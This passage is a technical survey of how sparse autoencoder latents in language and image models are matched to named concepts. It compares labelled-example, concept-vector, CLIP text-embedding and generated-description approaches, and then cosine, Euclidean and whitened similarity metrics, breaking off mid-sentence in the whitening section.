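# Matching sparse autoencoder features to human concepts, and choosing the similarity metric

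## What is matched: latents, their atoms and named concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few items from a long, learned list. Researchers train it on a language model or an image model, hoping that each item will correspond to something a person could name, such as a bridge or a bug in a program. The items come without names, so matching means deciding which item, if any, goes with which named concept.

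Most of a network's neurons don't stand for a single thing, so the simpler approach of naming neurons directly doesn't work well. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. For a given input, each layer has an activation vector, a list with one number per neuron. The network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property has a direction in the space of activation vectors instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap. Overlap may not fully explain mixed neurons, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two properties on perpendicular directions, without overlapping, also produce mixed neurons if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

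It is better to look for concepts in directions than in individual neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared a random sample of the learned units with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the units, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### Encoding and decoding

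The learned units are *latents*. Write a(x) for the network's activation vector on input x. For each latent j, the encoder computes one number, the latent's *activation*:

hⱼ(x) = ReLU(wⱼ · a(x) + cⱼ)

Here wⱼ is a learned vector, cⱼ a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction of the original vector:

â(x) = b + Σⱼ hⱼ(x) dⱼ

The vector dⱼ is the latent's *atom*, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many inputs,

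‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x) ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with a strength set by λ, and pushes most activations to zero. Templeton and colleagues used this version. Without the factor ‖dⱼ‖, training could reduce the penalty while keeping the same reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the atoms. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input.

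In a small example adapted from Shi and colleagues, a layer has two neurons and three latents whose atoms point 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Each encoder vector equals its atom, and the constants are zero. Encoding the vector (−1, 1.732) starts with its dot products with the three atoms, which are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into activations of 0, 2 and 0, and decoding gives 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.732), exactly the original vector. Two neurons can represent three properties this way, but the first neuron has a nonzero value for all three, so it seems to respond to a mixture of properties.

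The trick depends on sparsity. The vector (1, 1.732) combines two properties, as 2d₁ + 2d₂. Its activations are 1, 1 and 0, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.866), which has the right direction but half the length. If all three properties are present equally, their sum is the zero vector, the same as when none is present, so no decoder can separate the two cases.

Real autoencoders are much larger. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. In the largest, about 65% of the latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, so those latents had no activations to match to a concept.

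### What a latent offers for comparison

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a pair, the activation hⱼ and the atom dⱼ. Latents can therefore be compared by their directions or by their patterns of activity across inputs. They can also be compared by their effects, measured as the change in the network's output when hⱼ(x)dⱼ is subtracted from the activation vector.

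The best-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and all three kinds of evidence support that reading. The latents with the most similar atoms include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, in several languages and also in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge. However, the latent also activates more weakly on some other landmarks, and for most latents the three kinds of evidence may not agree as well.

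A *latent* is a learned unit of the autoencoder. A *feature* is a property of the network's own representation or behaviour, which a latent may or may not capture. A *concept* is a property that people can name and label in data. The literature uses these terms loosely (Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features"), but the distinction matters in practice. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them, so some features presumably had no latent. Latents can also lack corresponding features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

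Latents also don't always match named concepts exactly. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It was also active on division by zero, but inactive on typos in English prose. "Error in code" therefore fits it better than "typo", though the researchers suspected that many other latents covered other kinds of error.

### What an ontology adds

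Often the concepts come as an ontology, a fixed list of concepts with stated relations between them. WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words, groups synonyms and links the groups by "is a" (a corgi is a dog, and a dog is a canine). The Gene Ontology covers what genes' products do and where in the cell they do it. It uses both "is a" links (the mitotic cell cycle is a cell cycle) and "part of" links (the mitochondrial envelope is part of the mitochondrion). An inventory of relations lists ways things can be related. For example, Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, has a "place of birth" property that links a person to a location.

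These links change what counts as a correct match. With "is a", every example of the narrower concept is also an example of the broader one, so a latent for "dog" should be active on every picture of a corgi. This does not always hold for "part of". A relation like "place of birth" is even harder to match, because neither the person nor the place alone is an example of it.

### Why latents need not coincide with concepts

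The training loss contains only the activation vector, its reconstruction and the latents' activations, with no concept names or ontology unless someone adds a term that trains latents to fit chosen concepts. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right concepts either. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Suppose a system shows two states, u and v, equally often. One possible explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, each always producing its own state. Another is that one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces u two times in three and v otherwise, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but when v appears, the concept behind it is certain under the first explanation, while both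 concepts are equally likely under the second.

That example depends on randomness in how concepts produce states, which a standard autoencoder doesn't model. Experiments support the same conclusion, though. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with a known dictionary. Reconstruction was near-perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders contain information that smaller ones miss, and that the larger autoencoders' latents often decompose into combinations of a smaller one's latents. So neither size yields a complete list of indivisible units.

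In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four artificial features that occurred independently of one another, and it recovered all four perfectly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this for sparse, independent features. Concepts in an ontology, however, are dependent by construction, since every corgi is also a dog. This dependence causes absorption and merging, two of the three common failures.

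*Splitting* spreads one concept over several latents, each covering part of its cases. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This may be harmless, as both are easy to find, and whether one broad latent is better than several narrow ones depends on the use. But a search for the single best latent will miss part of the concept. Wider autoencoders split concepts more. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Claude autoencoder became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest.

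*Absorption* is worse because it is harder to see. A general latent is inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a latent for "starts with S" was active on most such words but inactive on "short", which had its own latent. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate latent for each, the word "short" activates both, and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent's atom is instead the sum of the two directions, the general latent can be inactive on that word. The reconstruction is unchanged, and the penalty falls to √2 λ, about 1.4λ. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the same pattern with dogs, where one latent represents Border Collies and another represents the remaining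 breeds. Anyone who labelled the second latent "dog" from its strongest examples would not see that it is inactive on Border Collies.

In *merging*, a single latent carries two concepts that tend to occur together. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of one "red triangle" latent in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". The sparsity penalty can encourage this, since it is lower for one active latent than for two. A shortage of latents can also cause it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with an autoencoder that had a single latent for two features. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent's direction included a component of the second about a quarter as large as its component of the first. The reconstruction term causes this kind of merging, which gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower, whereas absorption gets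 worse as it gets wider. A merged latent is not necessarily a mistake, since the network itself may represent the two concepts together.

### Three tasks under one name

Papers use "matching" for at least three tasks. The first is matching a latent to a concept, which requires labelled data. For example, to find the latent for each initial letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier per letter on Gemma's activation vectors, then chose the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the classifier's weights.

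Matching a latent to another latent needs no labels. Suvorikova and colleagues compare autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points to find which latents correspond. If one latent in a matched pair already has a name, that name can be applied to the other, but matching cannot supply a name when neither has one. Two autoencoders may well learn matching latents that fit no human concept.

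The last task is to use latents to match a term in one ontology to a term in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model each term in context, averages the latent activations over the term's tokens, and puts more weight on latents that are active on few terms. It then ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. For the class "trainstation" in NELL, a knowledge base that a program compiled from web pages, the top candidate in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, was the correct "RailwayStation". Two latents, one for railroads and one for stations, contributed 93% of the similarity. When the model's raw activation vectors were used instead, the correct answer ranked fifth.

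This is a good result about ontologies, but it is weaker evidence about single latents than it might seem, because the score sums contributions from many latents and can be right even if no single latent represents either term. The rest of this report mostly covers the first task, with methods borrowed from the second.

### What matches are for

People match latents to concepts to find concepts, monitor them or steer with them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to finding concepts. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline can search for latents that predict clicks, then work out what those latents mean. The evidence is less favorable for monitoring, where the concept is known from the start. *Position* cites tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers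 trained on latent activations did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the model's activation vectors.

Steering means adding a multiple of an atom to the activation vector, or fixing a latent's activation, to change the model's output. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that scores methods from 0 to 2. Latents scored 0.165, differences between class means 0.239, and prompting 0.894. Some of the latents' deficit came from how they were matched to concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the benchmark's automatic latent labels with supervised labelling and selection, steering with latents came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting.

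## Choosing what represents the latent and what represents the concept

A named concept starts out as a word and a latent as a set of numbers, so comparing them requires expressing both as values over the same inputs, vectors in the same space, or text. Researchers do this in four ways, which can lead to different latents for the same concept.

"Smile" is a convenient example for all four. It comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains autoencoders on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors (embeddings) in one shared space. The paper names latent 3552 "smile". The captions that activate it most include "portrait of a smiling boy" and "man smiling to the camera".

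### Labelled examples

The most direct method is to compare activations with labels. For example, someone labels a set of photographs by whether the person in each is smiling, runs the photographs through the network and the encoder, and looks for the latent whose activations best match the labels.

One way to define the best latent for a concept is by the difference in mean activation, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. For each of the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, they averaged every latent's activation over captions that mention the category and over random captions that don't, then chose the latent with the largest difference. This is quick, but it favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 on a fifth of the smiling photographs, another has an activation of 1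 on all of them, and each is inactive on all other photographs. The differences are 2 and 1, so the rule picks the first latent, even though it is inactive on four-fifths of the smiling photographs.

Counting cases avoids that problem. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a model that predicts protein structure. It counts a latent as active on an amino acid if the activation reaches 60% of the latent's maximum. Precision is the share of active positions that hold a given amino acid, and recall is the share of that amino acid's positions where the latent is active. The F1 score, covered later, combines the two. Raising the threshold can only lower recall and often raises precision, so these numbers mean little without the threshold. The paper also reports the correlation between label and activation, which takes weak activations into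 account.

Most of the problems come from the labels. A caption may not mention a smile that is obvious in the photograph, in which case a correct activation counts as an error. Concepts also often occur together. If most of the smiling photographs are portraits and most of the others are landscapes, a latent for faces will score nearly as well as one for smiles, so the negative examples should include plenty of unsmiling portraits.

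### Concept vectors

The same photographs can also yield a vector, to compare with every atom at once. The simplest construction is the difference of class means. Average the network's activation vectors over the smiling photographs, average them over the others, and subtract:

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋

The alternative is to train a linear classifier by fitting a vector w and a constant c so that w · a(x) + c is positive for smiling photographs and negative for the rest. The concept vector is then w. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) lists two assumptions behind such vectors. The concept's activation vectors must be linearly separable from the others, and they must be similar enough that one direction captures most of the concept's meaning.

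The two constructions can give different vectors because the difference of means ignores how activation vectors vary within each class. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with the same covariance matrix Σ. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) gives the share of cases that a scoring direction δ classifies correctly:

Φ( δᵀΔμ / (2√(δᵀΣδ)) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator measures the separation between the two class means along δ, and the denominator measures the spread within a class along δ. The direction Σ⁻¹Δμ maximises this ratio. It matches Δμ when the variation within a class is equal in all directions, but usually not otherwise. The formula seems reasonably accurate on real embeddings. For left-right relations in image-text models, its predictions differed from the observed accuracy by 0.016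 on average.

An example with two neurons shows how much the difference of means and a classifier's weights can differ. Suppose a smile adds 2 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so Δμ = (2, 0). Both neurons also respond to brightness, and within each class they have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier then points along (1, −0.8). The second neuron carries no information about smiles on its own, but subtracting it cancels much of the effect of brightness. This raises accuracy to 95%, from 84% when classifying along Δμ, but the cosine similarity between the two concept vectors is only 0.78. They differ because the difference of means estimates what a smile adds to the activation vector, while the classifier's weights are chosen to detect smiles.

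The difference of means also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. If 70% of the smiling photographs show women but only 50% of the others do, and the network adds directions, Δμ contains 0.2 times the direction for "woman". Balancing the share of women in the two sets removes this term. A classifier is less affected if the data include enough smiling men and unsmiling women.

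A weakness of classifiers is that many directions may separate the training examples about equally well, so training settings influence which one the classifier learns. When Walker rotated a concept vector, the classification loss stayed low over a fairly wide range of angles. For example, with balanced classes, the first step of training from zero weights goes exactly along Δμ, so stopping early gives a vector close to the difference of means.

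Walker's method finds pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two classes, takes the direction from one example to the other, and fits a vector to these directions. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, nearly all of the resulting vectors raised the output for the target digit more than the classifier's vectors did. A result from one small network isn't enough to recommend the method generally, but it shows that how a vector is constructed can change its effect as well as its direction.

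### Encoder vector or decoder vector

A latent also has two vectors, an encoder vector for detecting and an atom for reconstructing. Papers differ on which one they use as the latent's direction. *FailSAE* (2026), which predicts the failures of vision-language models, uses the encoder vector, while Lee and colleagues use the atom.

A latent's encoder vector and its atom can point in quite different directions even when the latent works perfectly. Take two latents with atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the first latent to be unaffected by the second's contribution, its encoder vector has to be perpendicular to d₂, for example w₁ = (1, −0.75). The dot product of w₁ is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, but its cosine similarity with d₁ is only 0.8.

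It therefore makes sense to compare a difference of means with atoms, and a classifier's weights with encoder vectors, as Chanin and colleagues did for initial letters. This argument is geometric, not experimental. Steering uses the atom in any case. A latent's activations are better evidence of when it is active than its atom or encoder vector, because its activity also depends on the constant cⱼ and, in a TopK autoencoder, on competition with other latents.

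### A shared space for images and text

With a model like CLIP, the embedding of a word can serve as the concept vector, so no one has to label anything. This works because CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption a high cosine similarity. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. They then named each latent after the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the latent's atom.

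In a user study, people judged whether the images that most activated a latent had something in common, and whether the latent's name fitted them. Latents whose atoms were closer to their words had more consistent images and tended to have more accurate names, so a low similarity is a sign that the name may be wrong. The method did less well on concepts fixed in advance. On a dataset of scenes with labelled attributes, the latents' names had a Jaccard index of 18.3 with the labels, compared with 22.0 for matching images directly to the attribute names in CLIP.

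Every latent gets a name, even if no word in the vocabulary fits it. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each latent the correct name. When the researchers removed "bridge" instead, the latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

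Later work added tests to reject bad names. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* requires a cosine similarity above 0.42, a best word that scores at least twice as high as the second-best, and no more than one concept per latent. The "smile" latent meets the first test with a similarity of 0.59. Only 140 of the 6,144 latents in the same autoencoder passed all the tests, perhaps partly because the vocabulary contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which makes it hard for any colour word to score twice as high as the second-best.

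The 0.42 threshold may not carry over to another pipeline. When the researchers subtracted the autoencoder's constant vector from the word embeddings, the best similarities fell to about 0.15–0.2, but over 95% of concepts kept the same best latent.

#### The gap between image and text embeddings

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. It traced this *modality gap* to the two encoders' random initialization and to the training objective, which preserves the separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that later researchers have proposed other causes, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training.

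*Hide and Seek* (2026) models the gap as a constant offset. The embedding of the word "smile" is then μ_text + v_smile, where μ_text is the average text embedding. Its dot product with an atom d has two parts:

d · μ_text + d · v_smile

Only the second part concerns smiles. If the task is to name a given latent, the first part is the same for every word and has little effect on which word scores highest. If the task is to find the latent for a given word, the first part matters more, because atoms that happen to point towards the average text embedding score higher for every word. Subtracting μ_text removes this bias.

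Subtracting the means does not close the whole gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measured distances of 0.52 to 1.08 between the image and text means of six models. Subtracting the means reduced these distances to about 0.01 but left the two distributions almost as different as before.

A concept can have different directions in images and in text, and centring doesn't remove this difference because it moves points without turning directions. Lee and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings, and found an image latent and a text latent that both represented baseball. The two latents' activations on matching images and captions had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their atoms was only 0.58. The "smile" latent's 0.59 may therefore be a good score for a match between an image direction and a word,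 even though it would look mediocre for two vectors from the same source.

This method works much worse for relations than for objects. *Discarded or Unreachable?* compared the direction that separates "left of" from "right of" in captions with the one that separates them in images. The two were nearly perpendicular in every model, with cosines of at most 0.079 in absolute value. The method would therefore be almost no help with the spatial relations in an ontology.

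*Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each latent by the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619, instead of comparing directions. This mostly works, but one latent responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly city names. Someone who saw only those words would probably have named it "cities".

### Generated descriptions

Most language models have no separate text encoder that shares a space with their inner layers, so the usual approach is to have another language model describe what activates each latent, and then match the description to concept names.

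The describing model needs examples from the latent's whole range of activations, since the strongest ones may not show what the latent does at weaker levels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, and asks for a property found only in the first set. From the captions for latent 3552, the model would probably produce a description like "people smiling". But "the word smile" would also fit the text, since one of the top captions begins "all smiles" and reports that a football player has signed a contract. The images that activate the latent support "people smiling".

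Labeling latents without a describing model takes less compute. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most. This method labeled 99% of the 131,072 latents in one autoencoder, but a list of tokens leaves out the context that a latent may depend on.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*) find latents for a concept word by embedding the word and the latents' descriptions with a sentence-embedding model, then keeping latents whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the word. Searching for "fox" in Gemma-2-2B consistently returned latents about Fox News. The descriptions may well have been correct, but the search matched the wrong sense of the word. Searching with a short definition,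 such as "fox, a wild animal related to dogs", should make this less likely. This kind of search also can't find a latent whose description is wrong.

#### Scoring a description

The main tests check whether a language model can use the description to predict activations on new examples.

In *simulation*, the model uses the latent's description to predict the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In *detection*, the model only identifies which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using detection and fuzzing together. A description that gives the right tokens but omits the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

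A description's score depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. "People's faces" would score well for the "smile" latent if the negatives were random captions, because few of those describe faces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder negatives, where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar atom is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so that neither evaluates its own.

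#### How reliable the scores are

The scores of individual latents are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored latents from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor.

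Detection scores stayed consistent when the descriptions were reworded, with a consistency of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. When a different model wrote the descriptions, consistency was 0.75 and 0.85. But it fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the examples were redrawn at random from the same text, and the consistency of simulation scores fell to about zero. For both scores, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hardly showed the problem, so a paper can report a stable average even when its list of best latents is close to random. Anyone who uses these scores to choose particular latents should repeat the test on several draws.

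Even a description that passes may not hold for other kinds of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested labels on the same content in Serbian, which has two alphabets, and found that they can fail systematically on languages and scripts that are less common in the training data. Users can't tell from the label where it will fail. The descriptions are also based only on what activates a latent, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out, so a good score is not evidence that the latent affects the model's behaviour in the way its description suggests.

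A low score can also have more than one cause. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of the autoencoder from failures of the model that describes its latents. A latent may respond to unrelated things, or a concept may be split arbitrarily between two latents, and rewording the description won't fix either problem. If the description has missed a shared word ending or topic, a better prompt may fix it. The system compares several independently generated descriptions and several scores for each latent, then leaves the diagnosis to a person. Agreement between descriptions is useful evidence, but language models with similar training may make the same mistake.

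| Route | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Inputs labelled for the concept, including near misses such as unsmiling portraits | Choosing a latent for something that accompanies the concept, such as faces for "smile" |
| Concept vector | The same labels, plus the network's activation vectors | Including a correlated concept in the vector, or comparing a classifier's weights with atoms |
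| Shared image and text space | A model such as CLIP and a list of candidate words | Accepting the nearest word when none fits, or missing a match because image and text directions differ |
| Generated description | Activating and inactive inputs, a language model and a text-embedding model | Accepting a description that is too broad, or matching the wrong sense of a word, such as Fox News for "fox" |

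## Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and whitened distances

A concept vector and an atom lie in the same space, so matching them requires choosing a measure of closeness. Most papers use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. The two often rank atoms identically but sometimes select different ones, and rescaling the space's coordinates can change the results of both.

For a concept vector v and an atom d, the *inner product* v · d is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The length of a vector is ‖v‖ = √(v · v). *Euclidean distance* is the length of the difference, ‖v − d‖. *Cosine similarity* is the inner product divided by both lengths:

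cos(v, d) = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. Lengthening either vector leaves the cosine unchanged but usually changes the Euclidean distance and the inner product.

### When distance and cosine agree

Expanding the squared distance shows how the three measures are related:

‖v − d‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 v · d

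If both vectors have length 1, their inner product is the cosine, and the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(v, d). A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0.9 to a distance of about 0.45. Ranking atoms from nearest to farthest therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest cosine.

The concept vector doesn't need length 1 for this. Its length is the same for every candidate, so if all atoms have length r, the squared distance is ‖v‖² + r² − 2r‖v‖ cos(v, d), which falls as the cosine rises. The rankings can differ only when the candidate atoms have unequal lengths. (When the task is to choose a concept for a given latent, the concept vectors are the ones that need equal lengths.)

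Many autoencoders have atoms of equal length. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales every atom to length 1 before each training step. Templeton and colleagues used a version without this constraint, so its atoms can differ in length.

Suppose the concept vector is (4, 3) and the two atoms are (5, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first atom is at a distance of √(1 + 9) = 3.16 and the second at √(10.24 + 5.76) = 4.00, so Euclidean distance selects the first. But the cosines are 0.8 and 1.0, so cosine similarity selects the second, which points in the same direction as the concept. The inner products are 20 and 5, which favour the first atom again.

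Which answer is better depends on whether the atoms' lengths mean anything. In the Templeton version they don't. Doubling an atom and halving its encoder vector and constant changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Two autoencoders that behave identically could therefore give different nearest atoms. (In a TopK autoencoder, rescaling one latent can change which activations are among the K largest, so the lengths are less arbitrary there.)

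Euclidean distance makes more sense after multiplying each atom by its latent's typical activation on examples of the concept. The result is what the latent usually adds to the reconstruction, in the same units as a difference of class means. Suppose the concept vector is (4, 3). If the atom (0.8, 0.6) has a typical activation of 5, it contributes (4, 3), and its distance from the concept is zero. If the atom (5, 0) has a typical activation of 1, its distance is still 3.16. Distance and cosine now agree that the first atom is the better match. They could still disagree about a latent that has the right direction but contributes too little, which may be worth knowing.

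Length also affects the encoder, because the dot product wⱼ · a(x) depends on the activation vector's length as well as its direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaces the dot product with a learned blend of cosine similarity and input length. At the same reconstruction quality, the resulting latents aligned with recognisable concepts far more often, though not on every task or at every depth. This result concerns training latents rather than matching them, but it suggests that some ordinary latents respond mainly to the length of their input, and such latents are poor matches for any concept, whichever metric selects them.

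### Distance under a one-to-one assignment

Matching a whole list of concepts to a whole list of latents changes the comparison slightly. Suppose each concept vector vᵢ gets a different atom, and every atom is used. The total squared distance is

Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ ‖dⱼ‖² − 2 Σ vᵢ · d₍ᵢ₎

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the atom assigned to concept i. The first two sums are the same for every assignment, so minimising the total squared distance is equivalent to maximising the total inner product.

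Minimising the total squared distance is still not the same as maximising the total cosine, because long atoms count for more. Suppose an atom of length 10 has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two unit-length concept vectors, and an atom of length 1 has cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with the same vectors. Matching the long atom to the first concept and the short atom to the second gives a total inner product of 9 + 0.1 = 9.1, compared with 8 + 0.9 = 8.9 for the reverse. The total cosines are 1.0 and 1.7, so maximising cosine selects the reverse. Minimising squared distance selects the first matching, which gives the long atom a slightly better match but leaves the short atom with a concept it barely resembles.

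The equivalence also requires every atom to have a partner. When fifty concepts are matched to 16,000 latents, the sum of the chosen atoms' lengths varies with the assignment, which directly affects the total distance.

#### SAE Match

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, the best-known use of squared distance, to match latents between layers of Gemma 2. The method looks for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest squared error between two autoencoders' weights, and needs no input data.

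These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold θ. SAE Match *folds* the thresholds into the weights by multiplying each atom by its latent's θ and dividing the encoder vector and constant by θ. This sets every threshold to 1 without changing the reconstruction. The atoms have similar lengths before folding, but afterwards their lengths reflect the scale of the activations, because thresholds tend to be higher in layers with longer activation vectors.

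A language model checked the matches by comparing existing descriptions of the paired latents and judging whether their meanings were the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements. Folding improved the matches by this measure and made matched latents more likely to be active together. It also lowered the squared error, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers measured the error on folded weights, and folded matching directly minimises that error.

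The reason for the improvement is less clear. Differences between thresholds within a layer could explain it. A general growth in scale from layer to layer can't explain it through the atoms alone, because multiplying all of a layer's atoms by the same number multiplies every inner product by that number and leaves the best assignment unchanged. Folding could also improve matching by shifting weight from the encoder vectors to the atoms, since SAE Match uses both and folding shrinks the encoder's errors while enlarging the decoder's. This shift would probably help, because matching by encoder vectors alone worked poorly, while matching by atoms alone worked about as well as using both.

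SAE Match also performed poorly in the early layers, with almost no pairs before the tenth layer judged to have the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the autoencoders, and choosing autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents improved the reconstructions. The typical squared error also varied between pairs of layers, so a cutoff chosen for one pair may not work for another.

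#### The later switch to cosine

In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped both the folding and the one-to-one requirement. They matched each latent to the atom with the highest cosine, even if another latent already had that match. Euclidean distance would give the same matches because they scaled the atoms to length 1. They also tested whether removing a matched latent's contribution at an earlier point in the model deactivated the later latent. The best match by cosine worked much better than a random choice from the top five, so the order of the scores is informative even among close candidates.

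Removing the one-to-one requirement may not change many pairs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), most latents that had the same one-to-one partner by encoder vector and by atom had a similar cosine when latents could share partners. Where sharing gave a higher cosine, the one-to-one matching had assigned the closer partner to another latent.

Computing the cosine similarity between atoms also takes little compute. Leask used it instead of comparing activations partly for this reason, and found that the two measures agreed closely for autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Above a cosine of 0.5, the coefficient of determination between them was 0.87. This supports using cosine to compare latents with each other. However, matches between atoms and concept vectors often have lower cosines, and the strong relationship above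 0.5 may not hold below it.

### Whitened distances

Cosine similarity weights every coordinate equally. But activation vectors often vary far more in some directions than in others, so two vectors can have a high cosine just because they share a component in one high-variance direction. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with R², a measure of how well a model fits. In one constructed example, the vectors carried no information about the second of two concepts, but a fit that assumed both still had an R² of 0.991, because one direction accounted for nearly all the variance.

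*Whitening* corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activation vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, one way to whiten is to rotate the space to Σ's eigenvectors and then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Euclidean distance in the new space is the *Mahalanobis distance* in the old one:

√( (v − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − d) )

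The whitened cosine is

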